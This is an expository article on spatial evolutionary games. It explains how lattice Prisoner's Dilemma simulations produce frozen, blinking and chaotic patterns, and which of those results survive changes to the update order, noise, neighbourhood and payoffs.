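# Zones, waves, long transients and punctuated equilibria in spatial evolutionary games: which dynamics are robust and which are artefacts of simulation

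## Games on a grid and what counts as an artefact

A spatial evolutionary game is a mathematical model of how behaviours spread among individuals who interact only with their neighbours. One player sits on each site of a lattice, a regular grid that is usually square. Every player follows a strategy, plays a simple game against its neighbours, and from time to time switches to the strategy of a neighbour who did better. This last step makes the game evolutionary. Strategies that score well become common because successful players leave more offspring or are imitated, without any player reasoning about what to do.

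Biologists, economists and statistical physicists have worked on these models, mostly since 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May reported that cooperation can survive on a grid, although it dies out in a population where everyone meets everyone. Most of what researchers know about the models comes from simulation, because the equations for thousands of players, each facing a different mix of neighbours, can rarely be solved. It can therefore be unclear whether a pattern results from local interaction, which is the idea under study, or from a choice the programmer had to make for the simulation to run.

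### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, so a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators would.

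Suppose first that there is no grid and everyone meets everyone equally often. The derivation in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Evolutionary Game Theory* needs only averages. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns xR + (1−x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1−x)P. The defector's lead is x(T−R) + (1−x)(P−S), and both terms are positive. Under the replicator equation, the standard description of a large mixed population, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

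$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D),$$

where f_C and f_D are the two average payoffs. Cooperators always earn less, so x falls towards zero from any starting share short of a fully cooperative population.

Nowak and May reduced the payoffs to a single parameter, b, usually between 1 and 2. Each player earns 1 from mutual cooperation, a defector earns b against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. The replicator equation for the share of cooperators, x, becomes dx/dt = −(b−1)x²(1−x), so cooperation keeps declining, but more and more slowly as defectors run out of cooperators to exploit. This is a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma because the payoff for mutual defection (P) equals the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S), so a player facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating. In their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth (2006) call it a weak Prisoner's Dilemma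 and note that Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour on the lattice when S was slightly below zero.

### One full cycle

On a lattice, each player interacts only with its neighbours. The von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four nearest sites, and the Moore neighbourhood of all eight surrounding sites. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, points out that this choice affects how strategies spread. With four neighbours, a strategy takes at least twice as long to cover a given distance diagonally as along the rows and columns, while with eight its top speed is the same in every direction.

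Luis Izquierdo, Segismundo Izquierdo and William Sandholm rebuild Nowak and May's model step by step in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of their online textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2024). In each cycle, every player plays once with each neighbour, adds up its payoffs, and revises its strategy by comparing totals. Nowak and May also had each player play one game against itself, which helps cooperators because a cooperator earns an extra 1 from it and a defector earns nothing. Self-play makes some sense if a site stands for a whole colony with one shared strategy, but much less if it stands for one animal.

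A small example of the cycle has b = 1.1, eight neighbours, no self-play, and a single defector in the middle of a lattice of cooperators. The defector earns 8 × 1.1 = 8.8, the cooperators touching it earn 7, and those further out earn 8. If every player copies the highest scorer in sight, all eight cooperators around the defector switch, forming a 3×3 square of defectors. Defectors earn nothing from one another, so in the next cycle those at the corners earn only 5.5 and those in the middle of each side 3.3, while cooperators just outside the square earn up to 7. The eight new defectors switch back, leaving the original defector alone again, and the two patterns alternate indefinitely.

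### How players revise

That example used the imitate-the-best rule, in which each player copies whichever player in its neighbourhood, itself included, scored highest. Hauert calls this rule "best takes over", and Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, call it unconditional imitation. Chance can enter only through ties. In Hauert's version a tied player keeps its strategy, whereas Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm have it pick one of the top scorers at random.

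The Fermi rule, named after a formula in statistical physics, is softer. A player looks at one randomly chosen neighbour and copies it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[(\text{own payoff} - \text{neighbour's payoff})/K]}.$$

K sets how noisy the decision is. When the two payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is one half. With K = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour who earned 0.2 more with probability 0.88, and one who earned 0.2 less with probability 0.12. As K shrinks towards zero, the player copies every better-off neighbour it looks at and never a worse-off one. As K grows very large, the probability approaches one half whatever the payoffs. Some authors write β for 1/K, and some average payoffs over the neighbours instead of adding them up. With eight neighbours, a given K applied to averages corresponds to a K eight times as large applied to totals, which is easy to miss when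 comparing papers.

A modeller also has to decide when players revise. Under simultaneous (synchronous) updating, all players revise at once, as in a species whose generations do not overlap. Under one-at-a-time (asynchronous) updating, players revise in random order, and each sees the current state of the lattice. Time is then usually measured in Monte Carlo steps, each made up of as many single updates as there are sites, so each site gets one turn per step on average. In each step, roughly 37% of the sites get no turn and others get several. Some programs instead give every player exactly one turn per step, in a freshly shuffled order.

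The single defector shows why this could matter. With b = 1.1 and one-at-a-time updating, the first neighbour to revise copies the defector, creating a pair of defectors that each earn 7 × 1.1 = 7.7. Every cooperator next to the pair also has a cooperating neighbour who earns 8, so it keeps cooperating. The two defectors keep defecting because no cooperator beside them earns more than 7. The pair therefore stays unchanged, and the blinking square never forms.

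### Players with a memory

These cooperators and defectors always make the same move. In the repeated game, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to earlier moves. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous with his computer tournaments. In a ten-round match at b = 1.5, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each, while a permanent defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 1.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. On a lattice, neighbours play a whole match before adding up their scores, and tit-for-tat competes for sites like any other strategy. Tit-for-tat always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, so neither outscores the other as long as nobody makes mistakes.

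### Four reported patterns

The same lattice can behave differently as the payoffs change. In the Stanford entry's examples, with T = 2.8, R = 1.1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, defectors take over within a few generations. Lowering T to 1.2 lets cooperators and defectors coexist in a pattern that alternates between two states. With T = 1.61, R = 1.01 and P = 0.01, cooperating and defecting regions keep invading each other without settling.

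Researchers have repeatedly reported four patterns in simulations like these and in versions with more strategies. A zone is a connected region that one strategy, or a few compatible ones, occupies for much longer than the typical time between a player's updates. A wave is the steady advance of a front, the moving boundary between two zones, and it can rotate when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A long transient is a long period before the lattice reaches its stationary state, the long-run condition in which strategy shares no longer drift. During this period, a strategy that will eventually die out can persist. Punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology, means long stretches of little change separated by short bursts in which new strategies displace the dominant ones.

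### Errors, artefacts and robust results

*Errors and artefacts in agent based modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes errors from artefacts, two ways in which a simulation can mislead the person who built it. An error occurs when the program does something other than what its developer believes it does. In the paper's smallest example, a standard computer evaluates 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 as slightly below zero. This is an error if the programmer meant ordinary arithmetic, but not if they meant to use the computer's rounded arithmetic.

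An artefact can occur in a program with no mistakes in it. Galán and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into core ones, which the modeller believes matter for the purpose of the model, and accessory ones, which are there only because a program has to specify every detail. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeller wrongly believes is harmless. Suppose someone explains a pattern by local interaction and happens to use square cells. If the pattern disappears on hexagonal cells, it depended on the square cells, and the explanation was wrong to attribute it to local interaction alone. Galán and colleagues add that an artefact stops being one when somebody discovers it. This follows from their definition, but the word is still useful for describing the original result.

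A robust result, by contrast, is still there after someone changes the features that are not part of the claim. For spatial games these are the changes to try:

- Updating order, switching between simultaneous and one-at-a-time. Researchers have argued about this one since 1993, and Roca and colleagues, in the review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), concluded that a real effect is "the exception rather than the rule".
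- Noise, for instance by letting players occasionally pick a strategy at random. Patterns that rely on perfect symmetry, or on a lattice frozen in place, are the obvious suspects.
- Neighbourhood. The textbook's chapter *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules* has a case, under imitate-the-best, in which about 90% of players cooperate with eight neighbours and none do once the Moore neighbourhood reaches two sites out. With the von Neumann shape, cooperation rises from about 75% to over 90% when the range goes from one site to two, and vanishes at three.
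- Grid size. Under pure imitation, a strategy that disappears from the lattice can never return, so chance alone will sooner or later leave a finite noisy lattice uniform. Szabó and Fáth note that the waiting time grows very rapidly with size. A small grid can therefore lose a strategy that a large one would keep for any practical length of time.
- Run length. Stopping too soon can pass off a dying strategy as a surviving one. Hauert himself warned of extremely long transients at some payoffs, and Roca and colleagues later objected that his runs with chance-based rules were more than ten times too short.
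- Starting state, meaning both the initial share of each strategy and its arrangement. When the lattice ends in a frozen pattern, Szabó and Fáth report, the final share of cooperators depends on the initial one.
- Random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. As Galán and colleagues remark, a striking outcome might turn up once in a thousand runs, and nobody would know without running the model many times.

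They also recommend rewriting the program from scratch and checking it against special cases that can be solved mathematically. Such checks sometimes show that a suspicious result is not an artefact. Simulating eight neighbours without self-play, Roca and colleagues found a singularity at exactly b = 1.4, out of line with the results at 1.3999 and 1.4001. The singularity belongs to the model, although it looks like a rounding problem because a corner defector in a 3×3 square compares 5b with 7, and adding 1.4 five times on a standard computer does not give exactly 7. Using payoffs of 5 and 7 in place of 1 and 1.4 leaves the game unchanged and makes every total a whole number, and the singularity survives a change of this kind.

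A result that fails a test may still be a real effect that holds only under stated conditions. Whether it is an artefact depends on what its author claimed. Simultaneous updating is an accessory assumption in a general argument that space favours cooperation, but it is a core assumption in a model of insects that all breed in the same week of the year. In that model, a result that depends on simultaneous updating is a finding about such insects.

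In *Robustness and fragility*, another chapter of the textbook, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm start from Nowak and May's setting with b = 1.85, on an 81×81 grid with self-play, simultaneous updating and no noise, where about 32% of players cooperate in the long run. Then they change one thing at a time. Letting players choose at random 4% of the time cuts cooperation to about 15%. At 5%, cooperation drops to about 3%, most of which comes from the random choices themselves. Removing self-play, updating players one at a time, or setting the payoff for mutual defection to 0.1 stops cooperation from emerging at all. The 32% figure is therefore correct for that exact model but a poor basis for any general claim about how space affects cooperation.

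At b = 1.3 they made all four changes together, with noise at 5%, and more than half the players still cooperated. Anyone who had tested only b = 1.85 would have concluded that cooperation on a grid was an artefact of the program. The runs at 1.3 still used the imitate-the-best rule and eight neighbours, so they support a claim about low temptation under that rule but don't show whether cooperation would survive under other imitation rules.

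## How regions of cooperation form and last

Cooperation survived all four changes at b = 1.3 because of how the players were arranged. With eight neighbours, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 8 in every cycle, while a defector surrounded by defectors scores nothing. Defectors can outscore everyone else, but only where they touch cooperators, so whether a block of cooperators survives depends on the scores along its edge.

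### A straight edge

If players do not play against themselves, a cooperator on a long straight boundary with defectors has two cooperators beside it, three behind it and three defectors in front, so it earns 5. A defector on the boundary touches three cooperators and earns 3b.

| Player | Score without self-play | Score with self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator behind the front row | 8 | 9 |
| Cooperator in the front row | 5 | 6 |
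| Defector in the front row | 3b | 3b |
| Defector behind the front row | 0 | 0 |

Under the imitate-the-best rule, a front-row defector compares its own payoff of 3b with the 5 earned by the cooperators it faces. If b is below 5/3, the whole front row of defectors switches, and the boundary moves forward one row per cycle. A front-row cooperator also sees the cooperators behind it, who earn 8, so it defects only if b exceeds 8/3. Between 5/3 and 8/3 nobody switches and the boundary stands still, even though the defectors on it outscore the cooperators they face.

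With self-play, the two thresholds move to 2 and 3. Robert May's *Necessity and Chance* also gives b = 2 as the limit below which a cooperator cluster of 2×2 or larger keeps growing.

These sums account for two of the collapses at b = 1.85. In Nowak and May's setting, the front-row cooperator earns 6 against the defector's 5.55, and cooperators advance. Without self-play, the cooperator earns only 5, and cooperators stop advancing. With self-play and a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection, the front-row defector earns an extra 0.6 from its five defecting neighbours and itself, which raises its total to 6.15, above the cooperator's 6. One-at-a-time updating changes none of these scores, so its effect must have another cause.

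To survive at larger b, a block also needs at least one cooperator surrounded entirely by other cooperators. In a 2×2 block each cooperator earns 3 without self-play, and the best-placed defectors beside it earn 2b, so the block dies once b passes 3/2. In a 3×3 block the centre earns 8 and every other cooperator touches it, so none of them defects until b reaches 8/3. In a strip two sites wide, no cooperator earns 8, however long the strip is, and the strip disappears in one cycle when b is above 5/3. Szabó and Fáth find that rectangles survive between 5/3 and 8/3 if both sides are at least three sites long. Wiederien and Udwadia (2004), in *Global Patterns from Local Interactions*, saw such rectangles survive in simulations at b = 1.70. On a 20×20 lattice that began with 1% or 10% defectors, defectors soon held between 84% and 97% of the sites, and the remaining cooperators formed rectangles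 of 3×3, 3×5 or 6×7.

### Why outcomes jump

A cooperator's total payoff is a whole number m, and a defector's is a whole number k times b. Changing b can therefore affect the outcome only when b crosses a break point m/k, where the two totals are equal. With eight neighbours and no self-play, there are ten break points between 1 and 2, from 8/7 to 7/4. Every payoff comparison on the lattice has the same result between adjacent break points, so b = 1.61 and b = 1.66 produce identical histories from the same starting configuration.

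A break point matters only if the payoff comparison behind it occurs somewhere on the lattice. Wiederien and Udwadia found that only five of the ten break points (6/5, 7/5, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4) changed the outcome when a 29×29 lattice started with a single defector. When it started with two defectors three sites apart, 8/7 and 4/3 also mattered.

The largest change in the dynamics comes when defectors can spread from the corners of their blocks. A defector at the corner of a square block touches five cooperators and earns 5b. Those cooperators also have cooperating neighbours who earn 8, or 9 with self-play, so they copy the defector only if b is above 8/5, or 9/5 with self-play. Below this threshold, defectors cannot break out of their blocks. Just above it, the corners of the blocks grow outward while the straight edges still retreat, and the lattice no longer settles as it does below the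 threshold.

Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, measured this jump with self-play. As b passed 9/5, the average share of cooperators fell from between 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.3. Below 9/5, cooperators formed a nearly static web across the lattice, and above it, blobs of both strategies moved, grew and collided. At every b they tried from 1.19 to 1.81, the total length of the border between cooperators and defectors grew in proportion to the lattice's area. They read this as a sign that the border is a fractal, but we would also expect it if a larger lattice holds more zones of the same size.

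There are fewer regimes when each player has four neighbours. An interior cooperator then earns 4, and a defector that touches three cooperators overtakes it at b = 4/3. A defector that touches two cooperators overtakes a cooperator earning 3 at b = 3/2. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, 2002) derives the outcome for every pair of T and P. With Nowak and May's payoffs, cooperators hold large domains when b is below 4/3, keep shifting when b is between 4/3 and 3/2, and survive only in small clusters when b is between 3/2 and 2. The payoffs that most textbooks use for the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) lie exactly on the boundary of the region where defectors take over from a random start, and cooperators die out on that boundary too.

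Sampling b at regular intervals can miss a regime. The regime between 8/5 and 5/3 is less than 0.07 wide. Hauert varied his payoffs in steps of 0.2, so his runs with eight neighbours tested the break point at 1.6, where ties matter, and then 1.8, missing this regime.

### Frozen and blinking patterns

When b is below 8/5, zones of cooperators grow from a random start until they meet. When two straight fronts approach each other, the strip of defectors between them loses one row on each side per cycle. If the strip began an even number of rows wide, it shrinks to two rows, both switch to cooperation at once, and the zones merge. If it began with an odd number, a single row remains. Each defector in that row touches six cooperators and earns 6b, while the cooperators beside it earn 5, so the row never switches.

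The line then spreads only if the 6b that its defectors earn exceeds the 8 that cooperators earn further back. Below b = 4/3 it does not, and the line stays as it is. Between 4/3 and 5/3, the cooperators beside the line copy it, and it widens to three rows. The outer rows then earn only 3b and switch back, so the line keeps alternating between one row and three. The odd-even rule is exact because all players update simultaneously. If they updated one at a time, the first defector to switch in a two-row strip would leave the others with more cooperators to exploit, and pieces of the strip could survive.

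In Szabó and Fáth's simulations, these leftovers join into a network of thin lines with blinking spots. Wiederien and Udwadia found the same pattern at b = 1.55. Some stretches of line repeated every two cycles and others every three, so the whole lattice repeated every six. When b is very close to 1, the leftovers are single sites. With self-play, a lone defector earns 8b, which is more than the 8 earned by the cooperators touching it but, as long as b is below 9/8, less than the 9 earned by those further out. The defector therefore persists without spreading.

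Such a pattern preserves traces of the starting state because the lines stay fixed once the fronts have met. The number of lines depends on the number of places where cooperation first took hold. Szabó and Fáth show the effect on a lattice of a million sites, with eight neighbours and no self-play. The final share of cooperators varied with the starting share at b = 1.35, where the pattern freezes or blinks, but with few exceptions it did not at b = 1.65, where both sides keep invading. When the starting share was low, the results of the ten runs at each setting varied widely.

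A rough count suggests why the initial share of cooperators can matter. At b = 1.65 the smallest square block that survives is 3×3. On a grid of a million sites, a random start with half the sites cooperating contains about 1,950 such blocks. With one-fifth cooperating, the expected number is one half, and the outcome depends on whether a block happens to form in the first few cycles. At b = 1.35 a 2×2 block can grow, and a start with one-fifth cooperators contains about 1,600 of them, although defectors that also exploit stray cooperators nearby will overrun some.

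Starting with more cooperators can leave fewer at the end. Schweitzer and colleagues found this in a variant with four neighbours in which each player also plays its neighbours' neighbours. Cooperators nearly died out in the first three generations and then recovered to about 95%. Provided they survived the early crash, their final share was lower when their starting share was higher. A few surviving clusters grow into a few large domains with little border between them, whereas many clusters leave many borders where defectors can persist.

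On small lattices, the starting share of defectors alone predicts very little about the outcome. In three 20×20 runs at b = 1.55, each starting with half defectors, Wiederien and Udwadia got universal defection after two cycles, a pattern that travelled round the lattice for ever, and a blinking line through a population of cooperators. When they added "ideal" cooperators, who never defect whatever their payoff, the final share of defectors rose at this b, because neighbouring defectors could keep exploiting them.

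Empty sites can instead help cooperators. Szabó and Fáth describe simulations by Vainstein and Arenzon (2001) with four neighbours in which removing up to about 5% of the sites raised the share of cooperators, because defectors cannot spread through an empty site or exploit cooperators from it. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) covers lattices with many more empty sites and other payoffs. In that paper, the share of cooperators still jumps at fixed payoff values, and cooperation does best at intermediate densities.

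### Epstein's Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma

In all these models the population is fixed and players copy one another. Joshua Epstein's *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998) removes both features. Its agents never change strategy. They move, grow rich or poor, have offspring and die.

The lattice has 30×30 sites, and its edges wrap round. One hundred agents start at random sites, each a cooperator or a defector for life. On its turn, an agent moves to a random site one step north, south, east or west and plays one game against a random neighbour. The payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = −5 and S = −6, and each player adds its payoff to its wealth. An agent dies if its wealth falls below zero. If its wealth exceeds 10 and there is an empty site beside it, it produces an offspring with the same strategy and gives it 6 units. Agents act one at a time, in an order that the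 program shuffles after every cycle.

Patches of cooperators had formed by cycle 15. By cycle 50 there were about five cooperators to each defector, and the ratio still held at cycle 1,000. Epstein then repeated the run 30 times with different random seeds and counted the agents at cycle 500. Cooperators averaged 779, with a range of 752 to 806, and defectors averaged 121, with a range of 93 to 148. The two averages add up to 900, the number of sites, so the lattice was full. Agents had nowhere to move, and new ones could be born only when deaths freed sites.

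In a full lattice, an agent's prospects depend on how many of its four neighbours defect. Epstein's payoffs imply these average gains per game:

| Defecting neighbours | Cooperator, R = 5 | Cooperator, R = 2 | Cooperator, R = 1 | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 3.25 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3.25 | −4 | −4.25 | −2.25 |

At R = 5, a cooperator on a straight edge, with one defecting neighbour, still gains wealth. A defector with three defecting neighbours runs out of wealth, so defectors can survive along the edge of a zone of cooperators but cannot form a zone of their own.

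Because a cooperator inside a zone could live forever and accumulate great wealth, Epstein next imposed a maximum age of 100 cycles. Over 30 runs, the population averaged 784 cooperators and 99 defectors. The numbers fluctuated more than without the limit, with defectors ranging from 45 to 160.

Epstein then lowered R. At R = 2, where a cooperator at the edge of a zone has an average payoff of zero, defectors did better and the swings grew larger. At R = 1, every cooperator next to a defector has a negative average payoff, and the zones grew and shrank. In the run he describes, cooperators dominated by cycle 60. Defectors then gathered around their zone and eroded it until almost nothing was left by cycle 160. The defectors then played mostly each other and died off, which cleared space for a new zone by cycle 240. Epstein compares this to predator-prey cycles.

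At R = 1 the outcome also depended on the random seed. In some runs the two types coexisted, in others cooperators took over the whole lattice, and in others cooperators died out and then the defectors did too. Cooperators could take over at R = 1, but never at R = 5, because they were sparser at R = 1, which gave the defectors a chance to destroy each other.

Epstein also tested mutation, with R back at 5 and a maximum age of 100. Each offspring had a 50% chance of getting the strategy its parent did not have, and cooperators were still present after 10,000 cycles. At that rate, half of newborns are cooperators on average, however low the payoff from cooperating. The run shows that the population can survive this much mutation, but it is little evidence of whether zones can resist mutants.

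Two other changes did lead to pure defection. One replaced the lattice with random pairing, and the other added 6 to every payoff, giving T = 12, R = 11, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, agents cannot run out of wealth, so they die only of old age, and defectors earn more. Epstein points out that charging 6 per game would restore the original model, and he conjectures that cooperation gains an advantage as conditions get harsher. However, a footnote reports that raising the payoffs by 10 and cutting the maximum age from 100 to 10 led, with the same seed, to a population of cooperators only. (The footnote prints R as 11, although 5 plus 10 is 15.) Cooperation therefore doesn't require negative payoffs, and the collapse after adding 6 is a result for that payoff setting and those lifespans.

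Epstein calls the survival of cooperation robust, based on his runs with 30 seeds, an age limit and mutation. He also says that the oscillations at R = 1 recur from seed to seed. He says the paradox that cooperators may do better at R = 1 than at R = 5 is not robust. He limits his claim to one lattice size, a small set of payoffs and the time spans he ran, and he asks for a wider search and, if possible, a mathematical treatment.

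### Rebuilding Epstein's model

Other modellers later rewrote the program from Epstein's printed description. Cooperators were again the majority, but the exact numbers were harder to reproduce. The description is ambiguous about details such as when a dead agent leaves its site and what age a newborn starts at. The modellers coded 128 combinations of seven such details and ran each 200 times. None reproduced the averages of 779 and 121 from Epstein's first run, and nobody has identified what those figures depend on. Six combinations were statistically indistinguishable from his run with an age limit, and all six updated agents one at a time.

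*Dynamical Modeling of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dorofeenko and Shorish, 2002) replaces the individual agents with equations for the density of cooperators and defectors at each place and level of wealth, assuming that the states of any two agents are statistically independent. The paper solves a version in which agents live along a line, with harsher payoffs for exploited cooperators and for pairs of defectors. A colony of cooperators formed with a layer of defectors at each end. Defectors had no free space to breed inside the colony and too few cooperators to live on outside it. The model has no 900-site grid or random seed, so the zone cannot be an artefact of either. The zone still depends on crowding, as it does on Epstein's packed lattice.

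*Dynamical Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gibaud 2017) proves results for a version of the game in which agents wander at random and play only when they share a site. When two defectors play, one of them, chosen by a coin toss, loses twice the usual penalty. If a cooperator's loss to a defector exceeds the reward R by a large enough factor, all cooperators eventually die, from any start with at least one defector. If R and T are large enough compared with the losses, there is a positive probability that the original cooperators and defectors never die. The theorems do not give the size of these factors, and the probability may be very small. For a simplified model without births or space, Gibaud also found that cooperators can survive indefinitely if their average gain per game is above zero. This average is calculated as in the table of gains above, but with the share of defectors in the population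 in place of their share among four neighbours.

In this result, space keeps that share low for most cooperators. Fast movement removes this effect, because agents who move quickly soon meet a cross-section of the population. Gibaud (2016), in *Spatialized Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma*, proved that a version of the model without births converges to one with random matching. Births and deaths can help cooperators in models with quite different rules. In the model in *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (2019), the birth rate depends on payoffs and local crowding, every individual has the same chance of dying, and a moderate death rate can favour cooperators.

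### Edges held by payoffs and edges held by the rule

An edge can hold because the cooperators on it score higher than the defectors they face, or only because the imitation rule lets them copy higher-scoring cooperators behind them. Comparing scores directly across the border distinguishes the two cases. With eight neighbours, no self-play and b below 5/3, a cooperator on a straight edge scores 5, more than the 3b scored by the defector opposite. Any rule that favours the higher scorer therefore moves the edge towards the defectors.

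When b is between 5/3 and 8/3, front-row defectors outscore front-row cooperators. The edge stays still only because each front-row cooperator copies the highest scorer in view, which is a cooperator behind it with a score of 8. If each player instead looked at one random neighbour and copied it if it had scored higher, a front-row cooperator would switch to defection three times in eight, while a front-row defector would never copy the cooperators it faces. The rectangles at b = 1.70 therefore depend on the exact copying rule, but not on simultaneous updating, because no player in a frozen pattern would switch, whatever the order of updating.

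With four neighbours per site, Hauert found that clusters with diagonal edges persist under imitate-the-best for b between 1 and 2, whichever way he updated the lattice. A cooperator on such an edge earns 2, and the defector facing it earns more, 2b. The cooperator keeps cooperating only because a cooperator behind it earns 4, which is higher still.

Even when b is below 5/3, cooperators reliably out-earn neighbouring defectors only along straight edges. A defector at the corner of its block earns 5b, while the five cooperators it touches earn 5, 6 or 7 each, so at any b above 1 it earns more than at least two of them. Noise and chance-based imitation roughen edges and create such corners, so frozen patterns are a poor guide to what happens under other rules.

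Epstein's zones do not depend on how agents compare scores, because his agents never imitate anyone. At R = 5, a cooperator at the edge of a zone can have one defector as a neighbour without its wealth falling below zero. However, the zones do depend on where zero lies on the payoff scale. In an imitation model where everyone has eight neighbours, adding 6 to every payoff raises every total by 48 and changes no decision, but the same addition in Epstein's model, with its original lifespans, wiped out the cooperators.

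## Chaotic patterns and the order of updating

In Nowak and May's model with eight neighbours and self-play, the lattice no longer settles quickly into a frozen or blinking pattern once b exceeds 9/5. Between 9/5 and 2, defectors spread from the corners of their blocks while cooperators advance along straight edges, so each side keeps gaining ground somewhere. Nowak and May's best-known pictures come from this range, which is also the source of the longest-running dispute about spatial games.

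### Kaleidoscopes and the 0.318 share

From a random start in this range, blocks of cooperators and defectors form, collide and break up without visibly repeating. *Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) describes small clusters of cooperators that grow until they come too close to one another, and "gliders", groups of cooperators that travel through the surrounding defectors.

If the lattice instead starts with a single defector in the middle of cooperators, every later pattern keeps the symmetry of the first, because the rule treats all directions alike. This produces a "kaleidoscope", a sequence of ornamental figures that Nowak and Sigmund compare to Persian carpets. Axelrod had published similar patterns in 1984, in which defection spread from a single permanent defector among tit-for-tat players on a grid and left snowflake shapes.

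The share of cooperators is far more regular than the patterns. It settles near 0.318 whether the run begins with one defector or a random mixture. Nowak and May derived 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.3178, from the shape of a very large symmetrical pattern, and were puzzled that it also fitted the irregular ones. Researchers call the dynamics chaotic because a small change in the starting pattern grows until the two runs have little in common site by site, even though their averages agree.

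With self-play, 9/5 is the last break point before 2, so runs from the same start are identical at b = 1.83, 1.85 and 1.95. The papers below can therefore be compared directly, although they use different values of b.

### One player at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance object to the global clock that simultaneous updating assumes. They accept that seasons can synchronise reproduction in some organisms, but argue that in most social settings players act at unrelated times and on information that may be late or wrong. A simulation of such a setting, they say, should use time steps so short that at most one player revises their strategy in each.

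They then repeated Nowak and May's kaleidoscope run on a 99×99 lattice with fixed edges and one defector in the centre. Simultaneous updating produced the symmetrical figure Nowak and May had published for generation 217. When players updated one at a time, with a generation defined so that they revised equally often on average, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. They report the same rapid collapse from any start with at least one defector.

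Huberman and Glance also tested a possible defence of simultaneous updating, that real players often react to old information. They still updated players one at a time, but let them compare scores from some time earlier. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived in the long run. With delays of several generations, the lattice also took longer to settle. They concluded that delays produce complicated dynamics of their own, which do not reduce to simultaneous updating. Even so, the experiment shows that cooperation can survive at this level of temptation without a global clock if players' information is old enough.

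### What the order changes

At b = 1.1, with eight neighbours and no self-play, the order of updating has only a mild effect. A lone defector repeatedly grows into a cluster and shrinks back when all players revise at once, and it grows into a stable pair when they revise one at a time.

At b = 1.3 the defectors in such a pair score 9.1 each, more than any cooperator can, so they do convert a third player. But growth soon stops, because once every defector touches at least two others, none earns more than 7.8. In these cases the order of updating determines whether the defectors oscillate or stay fixed, and cooperators keep the rest of the lattice either way.

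Above 9/5, the order of updating decides which strategy wins. In Nowak and May's setting at b = 1.85, a cooperator on a straight edge scores 6 and the defector facing it scores 5.55. When all players revise together, the whole front row of defectors switches and the edge moves forward. When players revise one at a time, a single defector switches first. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three, so their score rises to 7.4. The best-scoring cooperator they can see has 7, so they keep defecting. When the new cooperator revises again, its best-scoring neighbour is a defector with 7.4, so it switches back. Players along the edge switch back and forth, but the edge doesn't advance.

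Under one-at-a-time updating, straight edges stall when 4b is greater than 7, so they stall for any b between 7/4 and 2. Defectors at corners still score 5b, which is 9.25 at b = 1.85. That beats the 9 of the best-protected cooperator, so these defectors keep spreading. One-at-a-time updating therefore stops cooperators from gaining on straight edges but still lets defectors gain at corners. These sums fit the collapse of cooperation that Huberman and Glance saw, but they don't prove that defectors must win, since cooperators can still advance along diagonal edges.

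They may also explain why delays helped. If players go by scores from a generation ago, the defectors beside the first one to switch still compare their old score of 5.55 with a cooperator's 6. They switch too, and the row can advance before the defectors' higher score of 7.4 has any effect.

By the same arithmetic, a lone defector cannot spread under either order of updating when there is self-play and b is below 9/8. The finding that any starting defector leads to universal defection therefore holds for the payoffs that Huberman and Glance used but not at low temptation.

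### The replies

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied within a year. *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994) reported that cooperators and defectors still persist together when time is continuous, when chance plays a part in who wins a site, and when sites lie at random in two or three dimensions instead of on a regular lattice. A longer companion paper, *More Spatial Games* (1994), adds that a strategy with the higher average payoff can still decline steadily to extinction. The outcome depends on how players' payoffs compare with their neighbours' along the border between strategies, which is where the order of updating makes a difference.

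These papers used a rule with an adjustable exponent, m. Each player in a site's neighbourhood, including the site's current owner, takes the site with probability proportional to its score raised to the power m. At m = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the scores, and as m grows the rule approaches imitate-the-best. Nowak and colleagues varied m and b together under both orders of updating.

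In Nowak and Sigmund's summary of the results, cooperation at high temptation under imitate-the-best needs simultaneous updating, as Huberman and Glance had found. At m = 1, however, cooperators survived over a wider range of temptations when players revised one at a time, although the range was small under either order. Nowak and Sigmund conclude that the effect Huberman and Glance reported occurs in only a limited part of the possible payoffs and rules.

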